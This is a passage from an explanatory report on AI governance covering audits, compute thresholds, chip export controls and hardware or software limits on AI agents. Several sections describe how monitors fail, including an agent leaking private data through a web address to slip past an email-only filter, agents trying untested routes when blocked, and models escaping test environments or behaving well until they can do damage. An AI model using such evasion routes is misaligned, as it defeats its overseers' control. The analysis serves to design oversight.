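| Who repeats the work | Almost nobody | Independent engineers, for 20 percent of readings | No established body |
| Whether the company must take part | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |

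The EU's Code of Practice is a partial exception to the last row. Companies that sign it agree to independent evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote, and the researchers knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release.

Evaluators usually work under confidential contracts that set what they can test and publish. They depend on the company for access to its next model, so they have a reason to soften bad news even if the company doesn't pay them. Brundage and colleagues say evaluators may face this pressure but do not accuse any of them of giving in to it. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported differently when their incentives changed, which suggests that professional integrity is not enough protection.

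Most evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers. They typically get a few weeks before release, and often just days. The US and British government institutes, METR and the nonprofit Apollo Research have tested models in greater depth, in some cases with access to a model's written reasoning or to versions without the usual safeguards. METR also compared the full text of one company's safety document with the redacted version, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Evaluators have rarely, if ever, seen a model's training data or inner workings.

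Outside assessments also tend to examine models rather than companies. Brundage and colleagues know of no outside assessment of an AI company's safety culture. The incidents that led California to sue OpenAI happened during the company's own tests, so an evaluator who saw only the finished model would have had little chance of finding them.

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that describe how much an audit can prove. The best current audits reach the first level, where the auditor still relies heavily on what the company says. At the second, auditors would see more confidential information and examine the whole organization. Only the fourth could rule out significant deception by the company, and the third and fourth are not yet feasible. Today's audits can therefore catch a careless company's mistakes, but they cannot reliably expose a company determined to deceive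 its auditors. Financial auditing has the same weakness after more than a century of practice.

Financial auditing also shows how payment can compromise an auditor. Arthur Andersen audited Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud came to light in 2001, and earned about as much from consulting for it ($27 million) as from auditing it ($25 million). Brundage and colleagues list alternatives for AI, including payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry, but do not recommend any yet because there is little evidence about how well they work. The Gujarat experiment is some of the best evidence, and it supports a central fund, at least when combined with random assignment and repeat checks. Many of the proposal's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI or promote audits, so they have an interest in the field's growth, but they openly acknowledge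 how little current audits can show.

An auditor can also check a company carefully against a standard that is too weak. Gallagher makes this the main argument of *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article about the Midas Project's findings. Gallagher notes that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against the framework it wrote for SB 53, because the framework requires so little. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding. A later model scored 49 percent, which an auditor could confirm without knowing whether 50 percent was a sensible limit.

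Gallagher points to accounting, where a nonprofit board writes the standards instead of the companies under audit, and a federal regulator oversees the board. This arrangement would be harder to copy for AI because experts still disagree about what a safe model is. But even a basic rule applying the same limit to all of a company's models would have closed xAI's loophole.

### Why a model is harder to audit than a factory

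A regulator that applied the Gujarat reform to AI would assign evaluators at random, pay them from an industry levy and hire a second team to repeat a fifth of the tests. It would have few evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms for 473 plants in the first year, and any of them could measure smoke. AI has a handful of specialized organizations, with perhaps a few hundred full-time staff between them, and an expert on deception cannot easily replace an expert on biological weapons. The regulator might have to assign evaluators within each specialty and accept that some would see the same company every year.

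Repeating the tests would be harder still. In Gujarat, the engineers measured the same chimney or drain with the same technology, typically ten days after the auditor. An AI company may have updated its model by then. Gallagher reports that when Google released an upgraded mode of a model, it initially pointed to safety tests of an earlier version. But the upgrade scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where the earlier model had scored 31.1 percent. Google said further tests had confirmed the upgrade was safe, but an outside evaluator would have needed access to the new version to check.

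Two competent teams may get different results even from an unchanged model. If one tester fails to get dangerous instructions out of it, a more skilled one might still succeed, so when the teams disagree, the more alarming result is often the one to believe. Paying evaluators for agreement, as the Gujarat experiment did, could reward two teams for running the same shallow tests. It might be better to pay the second team for each serious problem the first one missed, as software companies pay outsiders for finding security flaws.

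The most serious harms are also too rare to show whether audits reduce them. The federal workplace study covered 13,251 workplaces with unusually high injury rates, and its main result was still just short of statistical significance. Suppose that ten AI developers operate for three years without a catastrophe. That makes 30 company-years, and the highest annual risk p that remains consistent with this record at the usual 95 percent confidence level is given by

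(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05

The answer is about 9.5 percent per company per year. A clean record would therefore be consistent with either an enormous or a negligible risk, so no regulator could use it to tell good auditors from bad ones.

Regulators could measure events that are more common than disasters, such as agents that escape their test environment or safeguards that fail during an attack. Aviation regulators treat near misses as warnings and require companies to report serious incidents. This method depends on common failures having the same causes as rare disasters, which is plausible for an agent that escapes a test but less so for a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious damage. Companies would also have to record and disclose their near misses, and most of the near misses that OpenAI acknowledged to California's investigators had never been made public.

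## Compute thresholds, customer checks and chip export controls

A developer can leave an incident out of its reports, but it can't train a large model without buying or renting thousands of specialized chips from someone else. Governments have tried to use this dependence in several ways. Training-compute thresholds attach duties to any model that takes more than a set amount of arithmetic to train. Customer checks require cloud companies to find out who is using the computing power they rent out. Export controls restrict which countries can buy the chips. These rules require less of the developer than an audit does, but they depend more on the honesty of other people.

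### Who counts the operations

Thresholds still depend heavily on developers, because they measure their own compute. The EU accepts the company's own estimate of whether a model has passed 10²⁵ operations. The American order set its threshold at 10²⁶. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), companies above it had to tell the government about their training plans, outline how they would reduce the hazards, and disclose the results of their tests for dangerous abilities. The order did not require any particular test. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but California later used the same threshold in SB 53.

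A false count is harder to sustain if someone else knows how many chips the company has. At the speed and efficiency in the earlier example, a developer needs about 3,250 H100s to reach 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, and about 32,500 to reach 10²⁶. Chip sellers and cloud companies would know about orders of that size, and a regulator could use their records to set a rough upper limit on how much computation the developer could have used for training. Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 requires them to report those records.

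### Why a fixed threshold covers less each year

Compute thresholds rely on training compute as a fair guide to what a model can do, but it becomes a worse guide as methods improve. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. An ability that took 10²⁵ operations when legislators wrote the law would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ three years later, or about 400 chips for 90 days instead of 3,250. Many more organizations could then reach that ability without crossing the threshold.

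Developers can also start from a model that someone else has trained, and the EU's rules leave out most such modifications.

Finally, a developer can shift compute from training a model to running it, which is called inference. A model often does better if it reasons for longer, or attempts a problem many times and keeps the best answer. Ansari gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training when the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ when it can do this extra work. None of the thresholds Ansari reviews includes inference compute.

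But inference also needs chips. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, compared with six in training. If the 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example makes 1,000 attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long, it performs 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. One H100 at 40 percent of its peak speed could do this in about three hours, and no rule about chips is likely to prevent it. A million such problems would occupy about 1,300 H100s for 90 days, which a cloud company could notice. The move toward inference therefore weakens training thresholds more than it weakens hardware controls.

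Ansari still considers thresholds useful as a first screen for models that need a closer look. Regulators can lower them as algorithms improve. But a lower threshold covers more developers, most of them harmless. In the EU, the AI Office's few evaluators would have to deal with them all.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

Banks must check who their customers are, so that criminals can't easily move money anonymously. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim to require the same of companies that rent out chips for advanced AI development. Heim and colleagues argue in a related proposal that cloud companies could also keep records for regulators, verify what developers tell them and help enforce the rules.

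A cloud company is in some ways a more reliable source of information about a training run than the developer. It bills by the chip and the hour, so it knows the maximum compute a customer could have used, even if it can't see what the customer was running. It also has less reason to hide a training run that isn't its own. But it may be reluctant to question large customers, who bring in a lot of money and may prefer a competitor that asks fewer questions. Paperwork checks alone will also miss a customer who rents through a front company.

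Each cloud company sees only its own share of a customer's work. In the earlier example, a developer used 3,900 chips to train a model just over the EU's threshold. If it had divided them equally among four cloud companies, each would have calculated that its share could perform at most 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Splitting a training run this way is slow and difficult because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and a regulator could detect it by combining the four companies' records.

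Customers who only run models are harder to check than those who train them. Few customers train models, and they commit to long jobs, while requests to a finished model arrive in huge numbers, often from other programs. Ansari points out that monitoring each request would intrude on users' privacy much more than recording who rented a large cluster.

Customer checks also matter for export controls, because a developer can use chips without importing them. In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the committee's chairman, Senator Tim Scott, cites reports that Chinese developers remotely use advanced American chips in places like Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Since no chip enters China, customs officers have nothing to stop. Finding out about this remote use depends on the data center's operator and on a local government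 that may have no rule against it.

### Export controls and the resale chain

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it still allows sales of Nvidia's H200 chips on a case-by-case basis, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Export controls have an advantage over the mechanisms in the earlier sections because they don't need the Chinese buyer's cooperation, but they do need almost everyone else's. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sells them to computer makers, who build them into servers and sell those to data centers or cloud companies, as its chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained in The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). The servers may then change hands again.

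A pending criminal case illustrates how this chain can fail. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two other people with diverting servers containing Nvidia chips to China. On December 8, they also charged Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company, and linked the alleged scheme to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had been Nvidia's customer. ChinaTechNews.com's *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026) puts the value of the servers at about $2.5 billion. The table combines that article's account with those in eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* and Gizmodo's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling $2.5 Billion of AI Tech*.

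| Who has to cooperate | What the controls need from them | What prosecutors allege |
|---|---|---|
| Server maker | To check who is really placing an order | Liaw and a colleague told a front company in Southeast Asia what to order |
| Buyer or reseller | To declare the true customer and destination | Shao used his companies to hide that orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China |
| Customs offices abroad | To notice that a shipment is going on to China | The defendants used "convoluted transshipment schemes" |
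| Inspectors | To tell a working server from a fake | Inspectors saw non-working replicas after the real servers had left for China |

These are allegations, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. The charges do not accuse Nvidia or Huang (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*).

If the account of the replicas is right, more frequent inspections of the same kind would not have helped, because an inspector who only counts machines will almost never detect a convincing fake. An inspector who switched on a few randomly chosen servers would do much better.

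The penalties are harsher than the fines under SB 53. Conspiring to break the export law carries up to 20 years in prison, and the other two charges carry up to five years each. The threat of prison deters only people American police can reach, and eWeek reported that one of the three original defendants was a fugitive.

### What Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate

At the Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Huang said publicly for the first time that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia had long denied this. Huang said the company follows the export rules but can't control how its chips move through the supply chain, and he guessed that the leaks came from its "customer's customer's customer."

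*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang made a more careful claim in his opening statement, saying Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would do so. This may well be true, but it depends on what Nvidia believed, and a company that asks its customers few questions can honestly believe they are not diverting chips. When Senator Elizabeth Warren brought up the earlier denials, Huang said they were not lies and that he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

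Nvidia eventually acted on its doubts about Megaspeed. Huang learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating the company. Nvidia staff later visited Megaspeed's data centers, but Megaspeed would not let them inspect some servers that were still in boxes. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

Nvidia could end sales without a court order or any help from Singapore, and few regulators can punish a foreign company so easily. But sales continued for at least five months after Huang learned of the investigation. Nvidia also has the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's old auditors, because it earns money from the companies it inspects. Huang had a personal conflict as well, an affair with a Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He denies giving her confidential information.

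### How many chips get through

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist of CNAS estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to rely on press reports and other incomplete public evidence. The median is more than the 100,000 chips that a frontier developer typically uses, but many buyers probably shared the smuggled chips.

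The number of chips in the criminal case can be estimated more crudely. If a server with eight chips sells for $400,000, then $2.5 billion buys 6,250 servers, or 50,000 chips. At $300,000 per server, it buys about 67,000 chips. If one developer had 50,000 chips and they were as fast as H100s, the developer could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, about fifteen times the EU's threshold. So even a single scheme could matter, if the allegations are right and most of the servers arrived.

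Both methods start from smuggling that someone discovered. A rise in prosecutions could mean more smuggling or better enforcement.

If officials seized one in three shipments of smuggled chips, a smuggler would have to buy 1.5 chips for every chip delivered, which a rich company or a government could afford. Cutting off the front companies and imprisoning the people who run them probably hinders smuggling more than seizures do, because both are harder to replace than a lost shipment.

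### Checking where a chip is

Some American legislators want exported chips to help prove their own location. One method relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometers per millisecond, and this one has to make the journey twice, so

distance ≤ 150 km × t

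where t is the time until the reply arrives, in milliseconds. A reply that reaches Singapore in 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,500 kilometers, which rules out mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip appear farther away.

The method assumes that the key is still inside the chip. A smuggler who extracted it could leave a copy in Singapore to respond on behalf of a chip in China. A smuggler could also keep the chip offline so that it never responds. Officials would then know that the chip was missing but would still have to find it, unless the chip itself enforced a limit by shutting down without a valid check. A chip that is in Singapore will pass the check even if someone in China is renting it.

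The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. The department could choose the mechanism, such as a location signal or "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, argues that audits should be random or at very short notice, since otherwise the buyer can prepare for them. The allegations about replica servers support this argument.

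Companies could also attest to where their chips are, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If the department accepted such statements without checking them, the law would add little protection against people who already falsify shipping documents.

As of December 9, 2026, the act was not yet law. The House had included it in its final version of the annual defense bill, and The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days. The same bill included the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment.

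The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

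Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Huang told the Senate that it helps to detect and prevent smuggling. This weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, although a tool for willing customers is very different from one that works against smugglers.

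China objects to all three measures. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported its reaction in July, when Congress was moving to put them into the defense bill. A year earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied having built. China has an interest in resisting checks that would expose smuggling, but honest buyers might also hesitate to depend on chips that a foreign government can track, and might look for another supplier.

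### Concentrated supply and substitution

Chips are easier to control than models because they can't be downloaded. Nvidia designs most of the advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A stage of production that most developers depend on and few firms control is called a chokepoint. Chokepoints give governments some power even over a hostile state that trains models in secret, where they can't enforce reporting requirements. Chips also become outdated, so a country that relies on smuggled chips has to keep smuggling in newer ones.

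Critics argue that the controls give China a reason to end this dependence. Chinese chipmakers gain customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and developers with few chips have to learn to use them efficiently. They will keep those skills if the controls end. Huang has long argued for looser controls, though Nvidia would profit from them. Ansari also cites Alexander's argument that highly capable open-weight models make chokepoints partly obsolete, because people can run these models without going through a few large cloud companies.

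These arguments mostly concern different periods. A competitive chip industry takes many years to build, so for now the controls probably deprive China of more computing power than its domestic substitutes provide. In ten years, they may have led China to stop depending on chips that the United States can restrict. Controls on chipmaking equipment could delay this, but they require the cooperation of allies such as the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

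Chip controls still look like one of the most enforceable ways to govern AI, especially against companies and small groups that can't organize smuggling on this scale. They are better at delaying a determined state and raising its costs than at stopping it from building advanced AI. The value of the delay depends on what governments and developers do with the time.

### What the gap between models can't show

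In December 2026, the best open-weight models were Chinese, and they were some months behind the strongest models that American companies had released. The gap may be larger, since the leading American developers also had stronger unreleased models.

The effect of the controls is the difference between where Chinese developers are and where they would have been without the controls. Nobody can observe the latter, so such a short lead does not show that the controls failed. The controls account for the whole gap if Chinese developers would otherwise have caught up completely, and for none of it if they would have trailed by just as much for other reasons, such as having less money. If they would have taken the lead, the effect is larger than the gap.

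Chinese developers have also had smuggled chips, rented chips and chips that the United States allowed them to buy, so the gap is weak evidence of what stricter or better-enforced controls would do. Published research and open-weight models also help them catch up, and chip controls do not stop that.

Comparing the best models also leaves out how many copies each side can run. Suppose two developers have equally good models, but one has ten times as many chips. Their models would score the same on most tests, but the developer with more chips could run ten times as many AI agents. For research or cyberattacks that use thousands of agents at once, that difference could matter more than a lead of a few months.

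## When a technical limit on computation can be enforced

Export controls restrict who can buy chips, but not what buyers run on them. Some researchers therefore want to build limits into the software or hardware that runs an AI system. Such a limit, called an execution boundary, blocks a forbidden computation or action when someone attempts it. If it works, nobody has to report honestly and there is no violation to punish. But it works only under certain conditions, which computer scientists have studied for more than fifty years.

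### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers. Until then it had mostly protected its machines by keeping outsiders away from them. This did not stop a legitimate user from writing a program to take over the operating system. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's solution, the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks the request against a list of what the program's user may do.

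Anderson gave three requirements for such a monitor:

- nobody can tamper with it;
- every request goes through it;
- it is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

A Honeywell computer of the time failed all three. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended this check during most of the operating system's work, including work it did for users. Treating the operating system as part of the monitor would not have helped, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyze fully. Teams that tried to break in had also succeeded several times.

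Anderson warned against relying on break-in attempts to show that a system is safe. A successful attempt reveals a flaw, but the system may still have flaws even if every attempt fails. The same is true when testers try to get dangerous instructions out of an AI model.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that if a monitor only watches a program run and stops it when it is about to break a rule, it can enforce only "safety properties." These are rules whose violation happens at a definite point and cannot be undone by anything the program does later.

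A monitor that can stop a program can enforce the rule that the program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file and, if so, stop it when it tries to send something. The monitor cannot enforce a rule that every customer who pays must eventually receive the service. However long a customer has waited, the service might still arrive, so the program never clearly breaks the rule. Stopping the program would also ensure that the customer got nothing.

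With a deadline, the violation would occur at a definite moment, but Schneider points out that a monitor still couldn't enforce the deadline, because it can't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) builds on this by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

A cap on the computation in a training run is a safety property, because one particular operation takes the total over the limit. A machine could enforce the cap by stopping the run before that operation. It could not enforce California's duty to report a serious incident within 15 days this way, because stopping a program does not make anyone write a report. Technical limits could replace some prohibitions, but duties to report, warn or repair will still depend on people and penalties.

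A monitor of this kind also can't precisely enforce the rule that a program must never reveal a secret. Whether a message reveals the secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a single run can't show that. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, describe a way around this for a file whose existence is secret. They would alter the program so that it always omits the file when listing a folder's contents. A company could similarly withhold customer records that an AI agent doesn't need, instead of searching the agent's messages for signs of them.

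### Why no checker can judge every program in advance

A regulator might prefer to check a program before it runs. McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, argues that this is impossible in general for AI agents because of Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem. The theorem states that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives the example of an agent staying within its refund limit.

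Suppose a company claims that its checker can always tell whether a program will exceed the refund limit. Someone could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then exceeds the limit if the checker approves it and pays nothing if the checker rejects it. The checker is wrong either way, and it can avoid the error only by sometimes giving no answer.

Pérez-Acle (2026) shows in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that watching a program for long enough will reveal any violation of a prohibition, but no amount of watching can clear every safe program. One example is a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question in November 2026. Running it for a million steps reveals no violation,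 but does not prove that the program is harmless.

Rice's theorem does not rule out a checker that is right about most programs, or a proof that one particular program is safe. It also assumes that programs can run forever. With a time limit, a checker can run the program until the limit, but Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must take almost that long on some programs. The problem was rare in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, but it is unavoidable when someone writes a program specifically to defeat the checker. The theorem is therefore a small obstacle to catching a careless developer's mistakes and a much larger one to stopping an adversarial developer, or an AI agent trying to get around its restrictions.

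### Controlling actions instead of predicting them

McCann's solution lets an agent's programs run any computation but gives them no direct access to the outside world. To send an email or change a database, a program has to submit a request to a single gate, which either carries it out or rejects it. The gate only checks whether the request has the right permission, so it doesn't need to analyze the program. In McCann's test system, running a program took about a quarter of a millisecond with or without the gate.

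Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove that if a rule forbids certain named actions, and a monitor sees every action and can stop it, the monitor can block all the forbidden actions without blocking any others. The monitor doesn't have to predict anything, because it waits until the program attempts an action. As McCann's own gate shows, rules of this kind are an exception to McCann's claim that no monitor can tell in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will break a policy.

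Many rules about meaning cannot be enforced perfectly. Amer and colleagues give the example of a program that performs only ordinary operations, such as writing a file, but writes something harmful. If the rule forbids files that would do damage when someone runs them, the monitor has to determine in advance whether a file is harmful, and Rice's theorem applies again. Another monitor can block the harmful action if it controls the machine that later runs the file.

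One of McCann's own examples has this problem. An agent can send emails, search a database and browse the web, but a filter checks only its emails. The agent takes private data from the database, hides it in a web address and opens that address in the browser. McCann says that a single gate would cover this route too. The gate would receive the request, but it would have to detect the private data in what looked like an ordinary request to open a web page. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026), which presents computer-checked proofs about McCann's design, acknowledges that an algorithm can decide whether a request goes through the gate but not, in general, whether its content is acceptable. The gate could allow only addresses on an approved list, which would stop this leak but also block a lot of useful browsing.

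Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, finds a similar division in the rules for an assistant that handles emails and payments. A gate can reliably limit how much the assistant pays each recipient per day, because it only has to keep a running total. It can also block every message after the user withdraws permission. But a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved people requires a judge to recognize personal data, and any such judge makes mistakes. The judge may also perform worse in use than in testing, because an agent whose email is blocked may try an approach the tests didn't include.

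Gaps in coverage add up quickly when an agent takes many actions. McCann calculates that if a monitor covers 99 percent of actions, and the gaps occur at random, the chance that at least one action in 100 escapes it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

An agent or user looking for a gap would probably find one sooner. McCann also concedes that most existing agent software would need rebuilding before a single gate could control everything it does, and that a gate enforces a bad rule as reliably as a good one.

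Pérez-Acle suggests three options for people who want a rule with a guarantee. They can require something visible, such as a signed statement before the program acts. They can allow only programs on a list they know how to check, and accept that this will exclude some harmless ones. Or they can enforce the rule while the program runs. All three tend to produce rules that are cruder than the concern behind them. For example, a machine can count operations, but the count is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

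### When the owner controls the machine

A software monitor is only as reliable as the people who control the machine it runs on. Anderson's panel assumed that the Air Force would guard its computers and that their hardware would work properly. An AI company can guard its computers in much the same way when customers use its models over the internet. The monitor then restricts the customers, but the company's own engineers can change it or switch it off.

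Someone with a copy of a model's weights can run them in software that has no monitor. This defeats both approaches, because that person doesn't have to submit a program to a checker or send its actions through a gate. The system fails because it doesn't meet Anderson's second requirement, that every request go through the monitor, and not because of Rice's theorem.

Hardware proposals would put the monitor in or beside the chip to make it hard for the owner to replace. They rely on digital signatures. Depending on the design, whoever holds the private signing key can approve software, vouch for a chip or allow it to keep running.

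### Secure boot

Secure boot, a common feature of personal computers, checks the firmware, which is the basic software that starts a machine and controls its parts. The manufacturer signs approved firmware with a private key, and the chip stores the matching public key in memory that the owner can't change. If the signature is wrong, the chip doesn't start, so the owner can't simply install different firmware that leaves out a limit on computation.

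Enforcement depends on the manufacturer keeping its private key secret and building the chip honestly. It also depends on the quality of the firmware, because a valid signature shows only that the manufacturer approved the firmware and nobody has altered it since. A flaw in the firmware could still let an attacker take control after the machine starts.

In 1972, Anderson warned that the people who built or maintained an operating system could leave a hidden "trap door" in it, and recommended that only staff with full security clearance write the critical parts. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems for safeguards built into AI chips. Inspectors could in principle scan a chip's circuits and compare them with its published design, but Baker and colleagues list this comparison as an unsolved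 research problem.

### Attestation

Secure boot works inside one machine. Attestation lets someone elsewhere check what software that machine is running. In a typical design, it has four steps:

1. As the machine starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it loads.
2. The person checking sends a random number, so that the owner can't reuse an old answer.
3. The chip signs the hash and the number with a private key stored inside it.
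4. The person checking confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip, and compares the hash with a list of approved software.

The manufacturer vouches for each chip's key, usually by signing a certificate for it. If the check fails, the chip keeps working, so any response has to come from the other party, for example by refusing to send the machine a model's weights.

Attestation relies on the signing key staying secret from the chip's owner, who may have years to work on the chip in private. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated commercial attestation systems. Attestation is still useful when the main threat is a remote attacker and someone trustworthy guards the building. When the owner is the suspect, a valid signature is much weaker evidence, unless inspectors can also visit and check for tampering.

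Even a truthful attestation may reveal little about what a chip is doing, since a developer can use the same training software to build a harmless model or a dangerous one. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could also record their activity for confidential analysis. As with location checks, a regulator would still need another way to find chips that never respond.

### Licenses that run out

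Offline licensing gives the owner a reason to stay in touch, because the chip stops or slows down without a new license. O'Gara and colleagues describe three parts:

- a license that permits a certain amount of computation;
- a meter that tracks how much of it the chip has used;
- a mechanism that throttles the chip when the license runs out.

The method is called offline because the chip can check the license without a connection to the issuer. Intel already uses a commercial version, selling licenses that unlock some of a chip's functions.

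The issuer signs each license with its private key, so the owner can't forge one. Each license names a single chip, so it can't be used on several, and has a number that rises with each renewal, to prevent reuse. The meter could track arithmetic, energy or data transfers. James Petrie, who worked out one version of the scheme, prefers to count clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because they are fairly easy to track and harder to tamper with.

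Licensing could make smuggling less attractive, because a smuggled chip would lose most of its value when its license expired. But the owner has physical access to the meter, the throttle and the memory that stores the count, so all three have to resist tampering. The count also has to persist when the power is off.

A chip's meter also can't measure how many other chips are working on the same job. Suppose that each license covers 10²¹ operations, about a month's work for an H100 at 40 percent of its peak speed. Eight licensed chips could perform 8 × 10²¹ operations, far below the thresholds in current laws. But 100,000 licensed chips could perform 10²⁶, the threshold in California's SB 53, without any of them exceeding its limit. The issuer would have to notice that one customer controlled all of them, and the customer could hide this by using front companies. O'Gara and colleagues discuss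 another option, encrypting the connections between chips so that the hardware can limit how many of them work together.

Shorter licenses reduce what a thief or smuggler gains but cause more trouble for honest users. With month-long licenses, a data center with 100,000 chips needs about 3,300 renewals a day. With one-day licenses it needs 100,000, and a technical failure at the issuer could shut down the whole data center within a day.

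The issuer would also have great power over its customers. O'Gara and colleagues mention that several parties could issue licenses together, which might reassure countries that don't trust one another. But requiring every party's signature would let any one of them shut down the chips by refusing, while requiring only one signature would let any one of them keep a violator's chips running.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

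A license limits how much a chip computes. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would allow more detailed rules, which the parties could update after the chips are in use. Baker and colleagues class them with monitoring devices outside the AI chip, which would intercept the data that chips send one another and check whether it matches the work their owner has declared.

A separate device has some advantages over safeguards inside the chip. It can be much simpler than an AI chip, which makes it easier to meet Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyze it completely. Rival parties could examine it together before anyone installs it. Some versions could work with existing chips, although Baker and colleagues say the strongest versions would need newly designed hardware around the chip.

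A device that finds a discrepancy could report it or, if its designers allow it, block the computation. Anyone with the keys to change its rules could use it to spy on the owner or to stop legitimate work. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. As with shared licensing, this raises the question of who can block a decision.

The device also has to identify what the chips are computing. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem, because a cheater could disguise a forbidden computation as a declared one. Comparing a recorded computation with a declared one is easier than predicting everything a program might do, so Rice's theorem doesn't make the problem hopeless. A trusted computer can repeat parts of the work and check whether the results match. These checks don't establish whether the declared work is safe.

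Finally, the owner must not be able to open the device or bypass it. A sealed enclosure could help, but O'Gara and colleagues note that it may be hard to build because AI chips need so much cooling. They also mention more drastic responses to tampering, such as disabling the hardware or deleting its data. These could deter an owner who wants to keep using the chips, but a false alarm would be very expensive.

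### Chips without safeguards

Most of these proposals would take years to cover a large share of the world's chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that major changes to an AI chip's design could take several years to reach production.

Suppose two million unprotected AI chips are in use when manufacturers switch to protected ones, and the total number of chips then doubles every year. After two years, the unprotected chips make up only a quarter of the total, but they could still supply 20 developers with 100,000 each. The risk declines as these chips wear out and newer ones outperform them. Attaching monitoring devices to the unprotected chips would help sooner, but only where their owners allow it.

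Baker and colleagues expect that people will probably be able to get around safeguards inside and outside the chip until research and infrastructure improve substantially. For now, hardware limits look most useful against owners who fear detection and allow inspections. The table lists the conditions a strong execution boundary would have to meet.

| Condition | What breaks it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
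| Every action goes through the monitor | An unmonitored tool, or an owner who installs different software | Control over the actions that still go through it |
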